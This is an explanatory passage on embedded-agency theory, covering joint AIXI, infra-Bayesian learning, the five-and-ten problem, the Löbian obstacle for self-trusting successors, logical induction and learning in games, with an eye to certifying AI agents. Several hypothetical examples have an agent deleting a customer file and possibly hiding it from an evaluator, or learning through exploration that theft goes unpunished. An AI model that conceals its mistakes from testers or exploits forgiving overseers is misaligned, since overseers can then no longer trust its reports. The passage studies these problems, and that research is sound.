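One natural response is to let the agent include itself in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only the percepts that follow. Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. The agent therefore learns from its own actions which program is more likely to be running, because programs that gave the action a high probability gain weight.

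Wyeth and Hutter test this design in a very simple environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. A person would spot the pattern within a few steps, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns it. The probability it assigns to the next reward matching the action repeatedly falls below 1 by at least some fixed amount, and the probability it assigns to every reward so far having matched tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps that second probability above some fixed positive number, because the copying rule is one of the short programs it considers.

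Joint AIXI still has a bounded loss, but the bound applies to the total over actions and percepts, and only the loss on percepts matters for choosing well. If the agent forecasts its own actions better than chance, it can lose as much on percepts as it gained on actions and stay within the bound.

Some programs stop producing output, so the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, the agent's forecasts converge to the truth in every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. In the copying example, the missing probability must therefore have been on the history ending, with hardly any of it on the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the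 question is open.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge a large caveat to their negative result. Their proof lets an adversary choose the agent's actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI is not computable either, so this does not rule the sequence out, but the agent's own policy might never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They assumed the worst case because joint AIXI's actions don't come from any of its hypotheses, so they had no useful guarantee about those actions. They prefer a version built on reflective oracles, a device that lets agents reason about others as powerful as themselves, though that version still needs unlimited computing power.

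### An agent made of cells

AIXI is an agent far more powerful than the worlds it considers. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead models the agent as a small part of a much larger computation, in order to formalize the big world hypothesis. This is the idea in reinforcement learning that the world is always bigger than the agent, so an agent does better to keep adapting than to look for one fixed solution.

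Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The next colour of each cell depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Simple as the rule is, a suitable arrangement of cells can run any computer program, including an agent. The agent is then a finite pattern in the grid, in which some cells serve as its input, others as its output, and the rest as its internal state. (Lewandowski and colleagues do not propose that anyone should actually build an agent this way.)

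An agent with $m$ internal cells has at most $2^m$ internal states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within that many steps, so it can't produce some sequences of behaviour. Adding cells raises the limit but doesn't remove it, since the grid is infinite. The agent also has a minimum size, which prevents it from observing the world in full detail, and each step of its thinking may take many steps of the grid.

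These limits hold whatever the agent is for. The claim about learning is different, because it depends on a particular objective, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K$ is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given sequence. The sequences here record the agent's own inputs and outputs. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but easy to predict from its past. An agent's capacity provably limits its interactivity, and an agent that seeks to maximise interactivity is provably suboptimal if it stops learning.

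The second result is less surprising given how they measure interactivity in practice. No program can compute $K$ in general, so they compare the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with that of the predictor as it keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The objective rewards the benefit of continued learning, but a thermostat might keep a room at 20 degrees perfectly well without learning anything.

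Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity captures what we want from adaptive agents, but they call this a thesis to reflect its "speculative and philosophical nature". In their experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks failed to sustain it, while purely linear ones succeeded, so giving an agent the goal of continued learning does not ensure that its network can keep learning.

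### Is the standard picture good enough?

The same paper contains the best argument that none of this matters much. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the dualistic picture is exactly right for an agent built from the same cells as its world, provided that everything that can reach the agent's internal cells over some number of steps passes through its input cells. The agent is then a policy with a memory, and the rest of the grid is an ordinary decision process of which the agent sees only a part.

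The server agent from the first section fails this condition, because its delete command changed its own notes without passing through its input.

Even a clean boundary doesn't restore realizability. The decision process on the other side has infinitely many states because it includes the rest of the grid, and a finite agent cannot hold a complete description of that grid's state among its hypotheses. So the theorem recovers the form of the standard picture, with its observations and actions, but not realizability, which the guarantees about actions depend on.

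How much an agent needs those guarantees depends on what it has to learn. A purchasing agent that will spend months among sellers who adapt to it needs them, but a question-answering model can do without them because it does not have to learn anything about its surroundings.

### Guarantees from partial hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020. It is meant to give guarantees for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. Each hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest under Knightian uncertainty, meaning the agent has no grounds for assigning particular probabilities. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the environments that fit the hypothesis, and picks the action for which that result is best.

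For the coin, such a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and may change from flip to flip. This is true, though less specific than either of the Bayesian learner's false hypotheses. In the worst case, heads has a 0.4 chance, so a dollar bet on it has an expected loss of 20 cents plus the fee. The same is true of tails, so the agent declines to bet and keeps the $960 that the Bayesian learner lost.

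Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an agent that has to learn which partial hypothesis is correct. In each round the learner picks an option $x$. An adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome and collects its reward. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

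$$R_T = T \cdot \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The first term is what someone who knew the true hypothesis could be sure of earning on average, and the second is what the learner earns. For a broad class of these problems, earlier work by Kosoy gave a learner whose regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If the regret were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall would be 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The learner may never find out everything the adversary could do, but it doesn't need to know about moves the adversary never makes.

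This weakens realizability but does not remove it, since one of the partial hypotheses must still be true. It also lowers the learner's benchmark to what the true hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the best the learner could earn in its actual environment.

The other difficulty is computation. Kosoy and Pathak present their work as a small step. They found a special case, with linear rewards and constraints, in which a reasonably fast algorithm achieves roughly $\sqrt{T}$ regret. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no fast algorithm for them and mostly doubt that one exists.

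The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which requires no assumptions about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best policy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in the corresponding bandit problem, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, so the guarantee is useless when the class is large.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent on these principles. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had some chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian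 agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty and assigned it no single probability.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

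The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, so its advantage lies in cases where nobody can supply that prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. That may be acceptable where a catastrophe is intolerable, but it would be a problem for a company whose purchasing agent turned down nearly every good offer. The method is also far from practical use. Aryal and colleagues tested it only on problems with a handful of outcomes and hypotheses, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment, and their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

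### The certifier's own model

A certifier is also an embedded agent. The conditions in a certificate come from the certifier's model of the deployment world, which contains the system, its users, the certifier and, once it is public, the certificate itself. Publishing the certificate can therefore change the world it describes. For example, if a certificate states that a purchasing agent is reliable for product listings of up to 500 words, a dishonest seller can read it and write a 600-word listing, which the certificate doesn't cover.

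Some systems may also have models larger than the certifier's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the self-driving cars of 2014 with an imaginary company's AI that talks with everyone and learns a model of society too large for any human mind. People designed most of the cars' street maps and rules, so a car's model of the world fitted easily inside that of its passengers, and engineers could specify a safe response to a cyclist on the right. The imaginary AI's designers could not write such safeguards, because they wouldn't understand the model the safeguards had to apply to.

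Using partial hypotheses, the certifier could write the conditions only as limits, such as the first section's limits on traffic and disk access, without describing how the server's world otherwise behaves. A guarantee that holds for everything within those limits also covers situations within them that the certifier never imagined. The certifier still has to justify assuming that deployment will stay within the limits, which is itself a realizability assumption. The agent's actions can make that assumption false, for instance if the agent installs a second program that writes to the disk.

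## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about itself?

An agent whose model covers its own behaviour, even roughly, has to use that model to compare its possible actions and to judge whether its later self, or a program it builds, will act well. Both tasks can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with how detailed the model is. Theorists usually demonstrate this with agents that act on mathematical proofs, and one theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, causes problems for both tasks.

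### Dividing by zero

To choose, an agent compares what would happen under each action. A common method is to work out how likely each outcome $B$ is, given each action $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the five is 0/0, which is undefined, and the agent can't calculate a value for the five to compare with the ten.

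Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid. Since a Bayesian reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, one that knows its own source code also knows its own action. Real agents fall short of this, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may still happen to know what they are about to do. (AIXI escapes because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.)

### The five-and-ten problem

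An undefined value would at least be easy to notice. It is worse if the agent derives a definite value that leads it to the wrong bill. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can happen with two short programs, an agent A and a universe U, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

A():
    spend some time looking for a proof of
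        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense. "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

The agent receives whichever amount it picks, five or ten. If it searches long enough for a proof that the five is better, it always takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten by default.

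The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any consistent formal theory strong enough to describe its own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "the theory proves $P$". Then

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

In words, if the theory proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it also proves $P$. This is surprising because "if it is provable, then it is true" sounds like a modest claim about any sentence, but Löb showed that a theory can prove it only for sentences that it also proves.

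Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent's search reaches this proof, or another one with $x > y$, and the agent returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent did not return 10, so the second half of $P$ is true automatically.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own theory can prove it.
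5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves $P$. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and $P$ is true. Since the agent doesn't take the ten, "if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 10" is also true. The mistake is in the decision rule, which uses a logician's "if … then" to predict what the agent would get by taking the ten. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

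The program is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof about both payoffs and take whichever action the proof showed to be better. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, since the correct proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the universe's program to be harder to analyse while paying the same amounts. This would make the correct proof longer but hardly lengthen the spurious one, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

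People don't get stuck in this way. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would involve, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the ten. The formal agent takes the five because it has an equally absurd idea of what taking the ten would involve.

The right answer is obvious to an outside observer, who can put a different agent into the problem and see what it earns. Demski and Garrabrant argue that anyone who does this has already separated the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. An evaluator can make that separation in a sandbox by resetting it and forcing a different action. The agent cannot do this from inside the problem, but it can sometimes try the other action.

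### Random exploration

A little uncertainty does not fix the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then probably do other disastrous things too. The probability of going right is now above zero, so the division works. But the result is a forecast of what would happen with damaged circuits, so an agent that goes left because of it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

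A better remedy is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent try every action now and then. Suppose an agent chooses between the bills 1,000 times and, in a random 1% of rounds, takes the one it thinks is worse. If it starts out believing that taking the $10 bill pays nothing, it will get about ten chances to find out otherwise, and it needs only one. After that, exploration costs it an average of five cents a round.

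The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest keeping exploration unpredictable with a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

Exploration can still mislead an agent. In another of their examples, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even if it could get away with it. A random theft is impossible to predict and may seem too much of a one-off to punish, so the agent could learn from exploring that stealing is safe, even though the interviewer would foresee a settled policy of theft and not hire it.

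With some made-up numbers, suppose the job pays $200 a night and a stolen object sells for $1,000. The guard steals at random on one night in a thousand, and its employer forgives it each time. Its records then support the first of these two figures:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{income} \mid \text{steals tonight, policy is honest}] = \$1{,}200$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{income} \mid \text{policy is to steal}] = \$0$$

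If an agent's records show that honest nights bring in $200 and it trusts them, it will start stealing, and the next interviewer will reject it. Exploration measured that figure accurately, but the agent needed a different one to choose its policy.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that such examples seem to involve something else in the environment that resembles the agent or can model it. The two figures would match for a slot machine, which pays the same whatever the player's habits.

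### Tests that force unusual actions

Evaluators do something similar to exploration when they make a system take an action it would rarely choose. Suppose a company wonders whether its purchasing agent should refuse every first offer. It overrides the agent and refuses the first offer in 1% of negotiations, and sellers cut their prices by 8%. But the sellers had set their opening prices for a buyer that usually accepts. Once the agent regularly refuses, they can raise their opening prices enough to cancel the saving.

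A forced action can also mislead an evaluator about how the system itself would behave. An evaluator might edit the server agent's record so that the agent appears to have deleted a customer's file, then watch whether it reports the loss. If it does, that is good evidence about how the current agent handles a mistake it finds in its record. It is weaker evidence about an agent that would delete the file deliberately. That agent has a different policy, which the test did not run, and whatever led it to delete the file might also lead it to hide the deletion.

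Forced actions are still a good way to learn about anything that doesn't depend on the policy, such as whether an alarm goes off or the backup works. To learn how sellers would respond to a policy, the company has to adopt it somewhere, perhaps in one region, and keep it until the sellers have adjusted.

### Trusting a successor

An agent also has to judge what its later versions will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city without planning each footstep, and trusts her future self to work out the rest. Researchers call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent has to be confident that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, even though it can't predict exactly what that future self will do.

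Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than it is. The agent can't check its successor's decisions one by one in advance. If a chess program could work out every move a stronger program would make, it would already play as well as that program. The agent has to rely on some general fact about its successor, such as the rule the successor uses to make decisions.

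Standard Bayesian theory cannot describe this situation, because its ideal reasoner, knowing that its successor will choose optimally, could work out every choice the successor will make.

The successor may be a new program or the same agent after more learning. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two, because an embedded agent's future self is also part of its environment.

### The Löbian obstacle

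Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) formally describes what goes wrong when such an agent relies on proofs. Suppose a version of the server agent runs a command $b$ only if its theory $T$ proves the sentence $\text{Safe}(b)$. It is considering replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before it switches, it must prove that everything the new program does will be safe.

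1. The new program's source code shows that it runs $b$ only if $T$ proves $\text{Safe}(b)$.
2. The agent needs to conclude that if the new program runs $b$, then $b$ is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$ for every command the new program might run.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this for a given command only if $T$ also proves that the command is safe.

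The agent can therefore vouch for the new program on a given command only if it can prove that the command is safe or that the program will never run it. It would have to check every command in advance, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

It can't add the missing step to $T$ as a general principle either. If $T$ contains "if $T$ proves that wiping the disk is safe, then it is safe", Löb's theorem implies that $T$ proves that wiping the disk is safe. The fully general principle also includes "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so $T$ would prove that 0 = 1. $T$ would then be inconsistent and prove every statement.

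The obstacle applies only to proofs that the agent hasn't seen. If the new program sent over each proof before acting, the old agent could check it line by line and would then have its own proof that the command was safe. But the old agent would have to keep running and approve every command.

A simple way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Start with a theory $T_0$ and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_1$ is consistent if $T_0$ is sound (proves only truths), because the principle is about $T_0$ and not about $T_1$ itself. An agent that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T_0$. By repeating the step, a designer could start with an agent that uses $T_{10}$ and get ten generations of successors. Each generation could prove less than the one before, and the last could not approve a successor. *A simple model of the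 Löbstacle* makes the same point about intelligence, that a naive model of one's successor cannot rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent.

A human certifier is in a better position than the agent, because the certifier doesn't have to use the agent's theory. Mathematicians can prove in set theory that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove only truths about numbers, so a certifier who accepts set theory can vouch for an agent that reasons in arithmetic, and for any number of successors that do the same. The argument fails when a successor uses a theory as strong as the certifier's own, or when the certifier leaves the next approval to the agent.

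*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent can do the same for itself. Any agent that acts on its proofs must believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this within the logic. According to the essay, this belief, which the agent holds outside the logic, removes the obstacle because the agent will then accept a proof in that logic from any source. People arguably treat arithmetic this way. But if the agent's successor also acts on such a belief, the agent has to trust both the successor's logic and the successor's belief, and its own belief covers only the logic.

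### The procrastination paradox

A designer could instead build an agent that trusts its successors without grounds. Suppose the server agent must install a security update but has no deadline. Each night it can install the update or leave the job to the next night's version of itself, and its rule permits either choice as long as the server is sure to get the update eventually.

Tonight's version reasons that tomorrow's will follow the same rule, so the server will get the update even if it waits. Waiting is therefore permitted, and it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, as does every later version. The server never gets the update, although every version concluded that it would.

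With a deadline of 30 nights, the version on the last night would have no later version to leave the job to, so it would install the update. The earlier versions would then have been right to trust it. An agent that preferred the update sooner would also have a reason not to wait. The paradox affects agents that accept any plan that gets the job done eventually, and whose trust in each version rests only on trust in the next.

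According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Marcello's Waterfall, an early solution to the Löbian obstacle, had this fault. The essay names two constructions that avoid it, a modified version called the Consistency Waterfall and a separate one called Parametric Polymorphism. But Demski and Garrabrant note that results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above some threshold. An agent that looks for the best outcome needs a stronger theory.

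The successor also has to keep whatever made the first agent safe. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* describes a safety measure, the quantilizer, that probably doesn't tile. A quantilizer is an agent that starts with a range of ordinary actions its designers trust, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. If the estimates for ordinary actions are off by an average of at most $c$, the agent overestimates the action it picks by at most $c/f$ on average. With an average error of $1 and a fraction of 1%, the limit is $100. A certificate could use a bound like this, but the agent's rule gives it no reason to build a successor that is also a quantilizer.

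### Logical induction

Another way round Löb's theorem is to give up proof as the standard for action. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent could then have a high degree of trust in its successor without proving that the successor is always right.

To reason about itself, an agent needs probabilities for logical and mathematical facts that it hasn't worked out yet. A person who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7. Assigning such probabilities systematically is difficult. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computer program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If a Bayesian agent starts with a faulty assignment and updates it on each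 new proof, its beliefs can swing wildly, as they did for the learner with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin.

A reasoner's probabilities are usually considered good if no bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it would accept and that is certain to lose it money. This standard is too strict here, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always win. Logical induction, a framework that Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016, requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, as judged by how long the betting strategy's description is and how much computation it needs. Demski and colleagues report that such reasoners have many desirable properties, including some that concern reasoning about themselves.

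A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to compute much. This gives little assurance about any particular early decision, and it also causes a problem for the theory of trust that Demski and colleagues want to build on logical induction.

### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference. One agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything:

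$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\bigr]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has observed, $a$ is an action, $u$ is the agent's utility and $p$ is its set of beliefs before any update.

A betting problem shows why this matters for trust. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself into one that pays, if it could. The updateless agent pays after heads without needing to rewrite itself.

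An agent can still fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. It forgets the first press before making the second, though it knows which press it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to pressing red the other time, red is worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1-q)$. Red looks better whenever $q$ is above two-thirds, so an agent that starts with the wrong expectation can press red both times and get only $5. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always presses green.

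In their main theorem, Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't. They need five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot force further modifications |
| Fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as only pretending to modify it and then giving that response anyway |
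| Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it will choose on its own is also the one that fits best with its other choice |
| Knowledge of its own procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the rule above |
| Faith in its own choice | The agent expects its other choice to bring at least as much as the best combination of the two choices would |

The proof starts with a modification that would force the agent to give a particular response later. By fairness, making this modification is worth no more than pretending to make it and then giving the same response voluntarily, which is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later response. The agent already expects its later self to do its part of that best combination, so it gains nothing by forcing it to.

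The last assumption requires the agent to know how good its later self's response will be, or at least not to underestimate it, though the agent doesn't have to know which response that will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that this requirement almost defeats the purpose. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

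Demski and colleagues want to replace the assumption with a realistic account of an agent that is still working things out, starting from logical induction. But an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are nearly arbitrary. They propose extra conditions that might reconcile the two, but have not proved that these would.

Even a finished theorem of this kind would provide only part of what is needed to certify an agent. An agent with no strict preference for changing itself might still do so when the options are tied. The theorem also applies to an agent with harmful goals, which would have no more reason to change them, so a certifier would need separate evidence that the original agent was safe.

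The server agent's accidental deletion of its own notes also falls outside the theorem, because Demski and colleagues treat self-modifying actions as a separate class with known, certain effects. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) reports a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, that comes closer to this case by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, Demski has since turned from perfecting decision theory to modelling what happens in AI laboratories. He uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, to study when one should trust the other.

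### Systems that do not act on proofs

One objection is that limits like Löb's may rarely matter in practice. Today's language-model agents don't search for a proof before they act, and if offered a choice between $5 and $10, they would presumably take the $10. Engineers also routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can do so for every program.

Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They write that they study agents that know their own actions because there is no satisfactory account of how an agent inside the world compares its options, not because they worry that intelligent machines will one day run into this problem. The account is missing even for an agent that knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They compare themselves to a theorist whose model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs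 people do run, but who meets a programmer who dismisses the model because nobody could ever run it.

This is a good defence of the research, but it also limits what we can conclude from the puzzles. The five-and-ten problem is not evidence that a purchasing agent will misjudge a price. The Löbian obstacle doesn't rule out an AI system safely helping to build its successor, because a company can test the successor without a proof. But without a theory of trust, the company can't turn evidence about one version into a general guarantee about later ones, so it has to gather new evidence each time.

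The security guard example applies more directly to current systems because it doesn't depend on proofs, only on someone else being able to predict what the agent usually does. A seller who has seen a few weeks of a purchasing agent's orders can do that.

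## Can agents learn to predict one another?

A purchasing agent can study its sellers just as they study it, so each side is trying to forecast behaviour that depends on the other's forecast. The weather is also hard to predict, but forecasts don't affect it.

Realizability is harder to satisfy when agents learn about each other. Game theorists call this form of the condition a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to how the others actually play. Demski and Garrabrant note that realizability may be unrealistic in machine learning. A theorist can usually still assume it without contradiction, but in games the assumption can be inconsistent.

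### Forecasts that change the outcome

The road builders who read a map and then defy it are the simplest case. Suppose the road can go east or west, and the mapmaker publishes a probability $p$ that it will go east. The builders go west if $p$ is above one half and east if it is below, so a forecast of 90% east guarantees a road to the west. The only forecast that can be right is one half, and only if the builders then toss a fair coin.

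A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a purchasing agent tends to buy from whichever seller a market analyst publicly predicts it will choose. A forecast that it will choose seller A would then be accurate, and so would a forecast that it will choose seller B, so the analyst can steer the agent by choosing which one to publish. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent also has some power, because the way it responds to forecasts determines which ones can come true. If it always chose a different seller from the one forecast, the analyst could not publish an accurate forecast.

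Someone who can model an agent can learn even from what the agent chooses not to reveal. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, under rules that reward him for honesty, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. She loses nothing when she shows a low card. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents a game. Never showing a card is therefore the better policy, even though showing a low card would reduce her loss once she has drawn it.

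### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides are the same, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. The obvious strategy is to run the other program to find out which side it will show, then choose the winning side. If only one player does this, it wins every round. If both do, the matcher's program runs its opponent's program, which runs the matcher's program, and so on forever, so neither shows a coin.

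*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem of mutual prediction to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think. A time limit would end this loop of reasoning about each other's reasoning, but a player with enough extra time could then simulate the other to the end and win.

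Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Write $U_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi_i$ for its strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any other strategy $\pi_i'$:

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\le\; U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \varepsilon$$

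When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is an exact equilibrium. If the matcher's opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the matcher wins with probability $q$ by showing heads and $1-q$ by showing tails. Unless $q$ is one half, the matcher should always show the likelier side, and the opponent would then do better by changing. The only equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly.

This avoids the infinite loop, but Demski and Garrabrant object that it works by telling the agents what the world looks like, which a learning agent has to find out for itself. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to begin at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random, but you might well choose paper if your opponent has usually chosen rock.

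### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer gave conditions under which learning leads to equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues summarise their setting, in which players repeat the same game for ever. Each player sees every move, knows its own payoffs and starts with a prior over the others' strategies. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays the best response to them. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another, and their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

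The difficulty is finding priors that meet the condition. Meulemans and colleagues show why with two players who each consider some set of strategies for the other:

1. Player 1 works out its best response to its beliefs about player 2. This strategy may not be in the set that player 2 considers.
2. We can add it to that set, but this changes player 2's beliefs, and so player 2's best response.
3. Player 2's new strategy may not be in the set that player 1 considers, so we add it there.
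4. This changes player 1's best response, and we are back at the start.

We need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members. Small sets like this are easy to find. One example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only "grim trigger" strategies, which cooperate until a set round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. A player who is fairly sure that the other will defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, which is also a grim trigger strategy. The set therefore has a grain of truth, but it covers only one known game and one kind of opponent.

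Considering every possible strategy does not work either, because there are uncountably many, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

### Two impossibility results

Several theorists concluded that no rich set could work. Wyeth and colleagues describe a result by Nachbar (1997, 2005) for games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and it is a disadvantage to reveal your action first. He showed that no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

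- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

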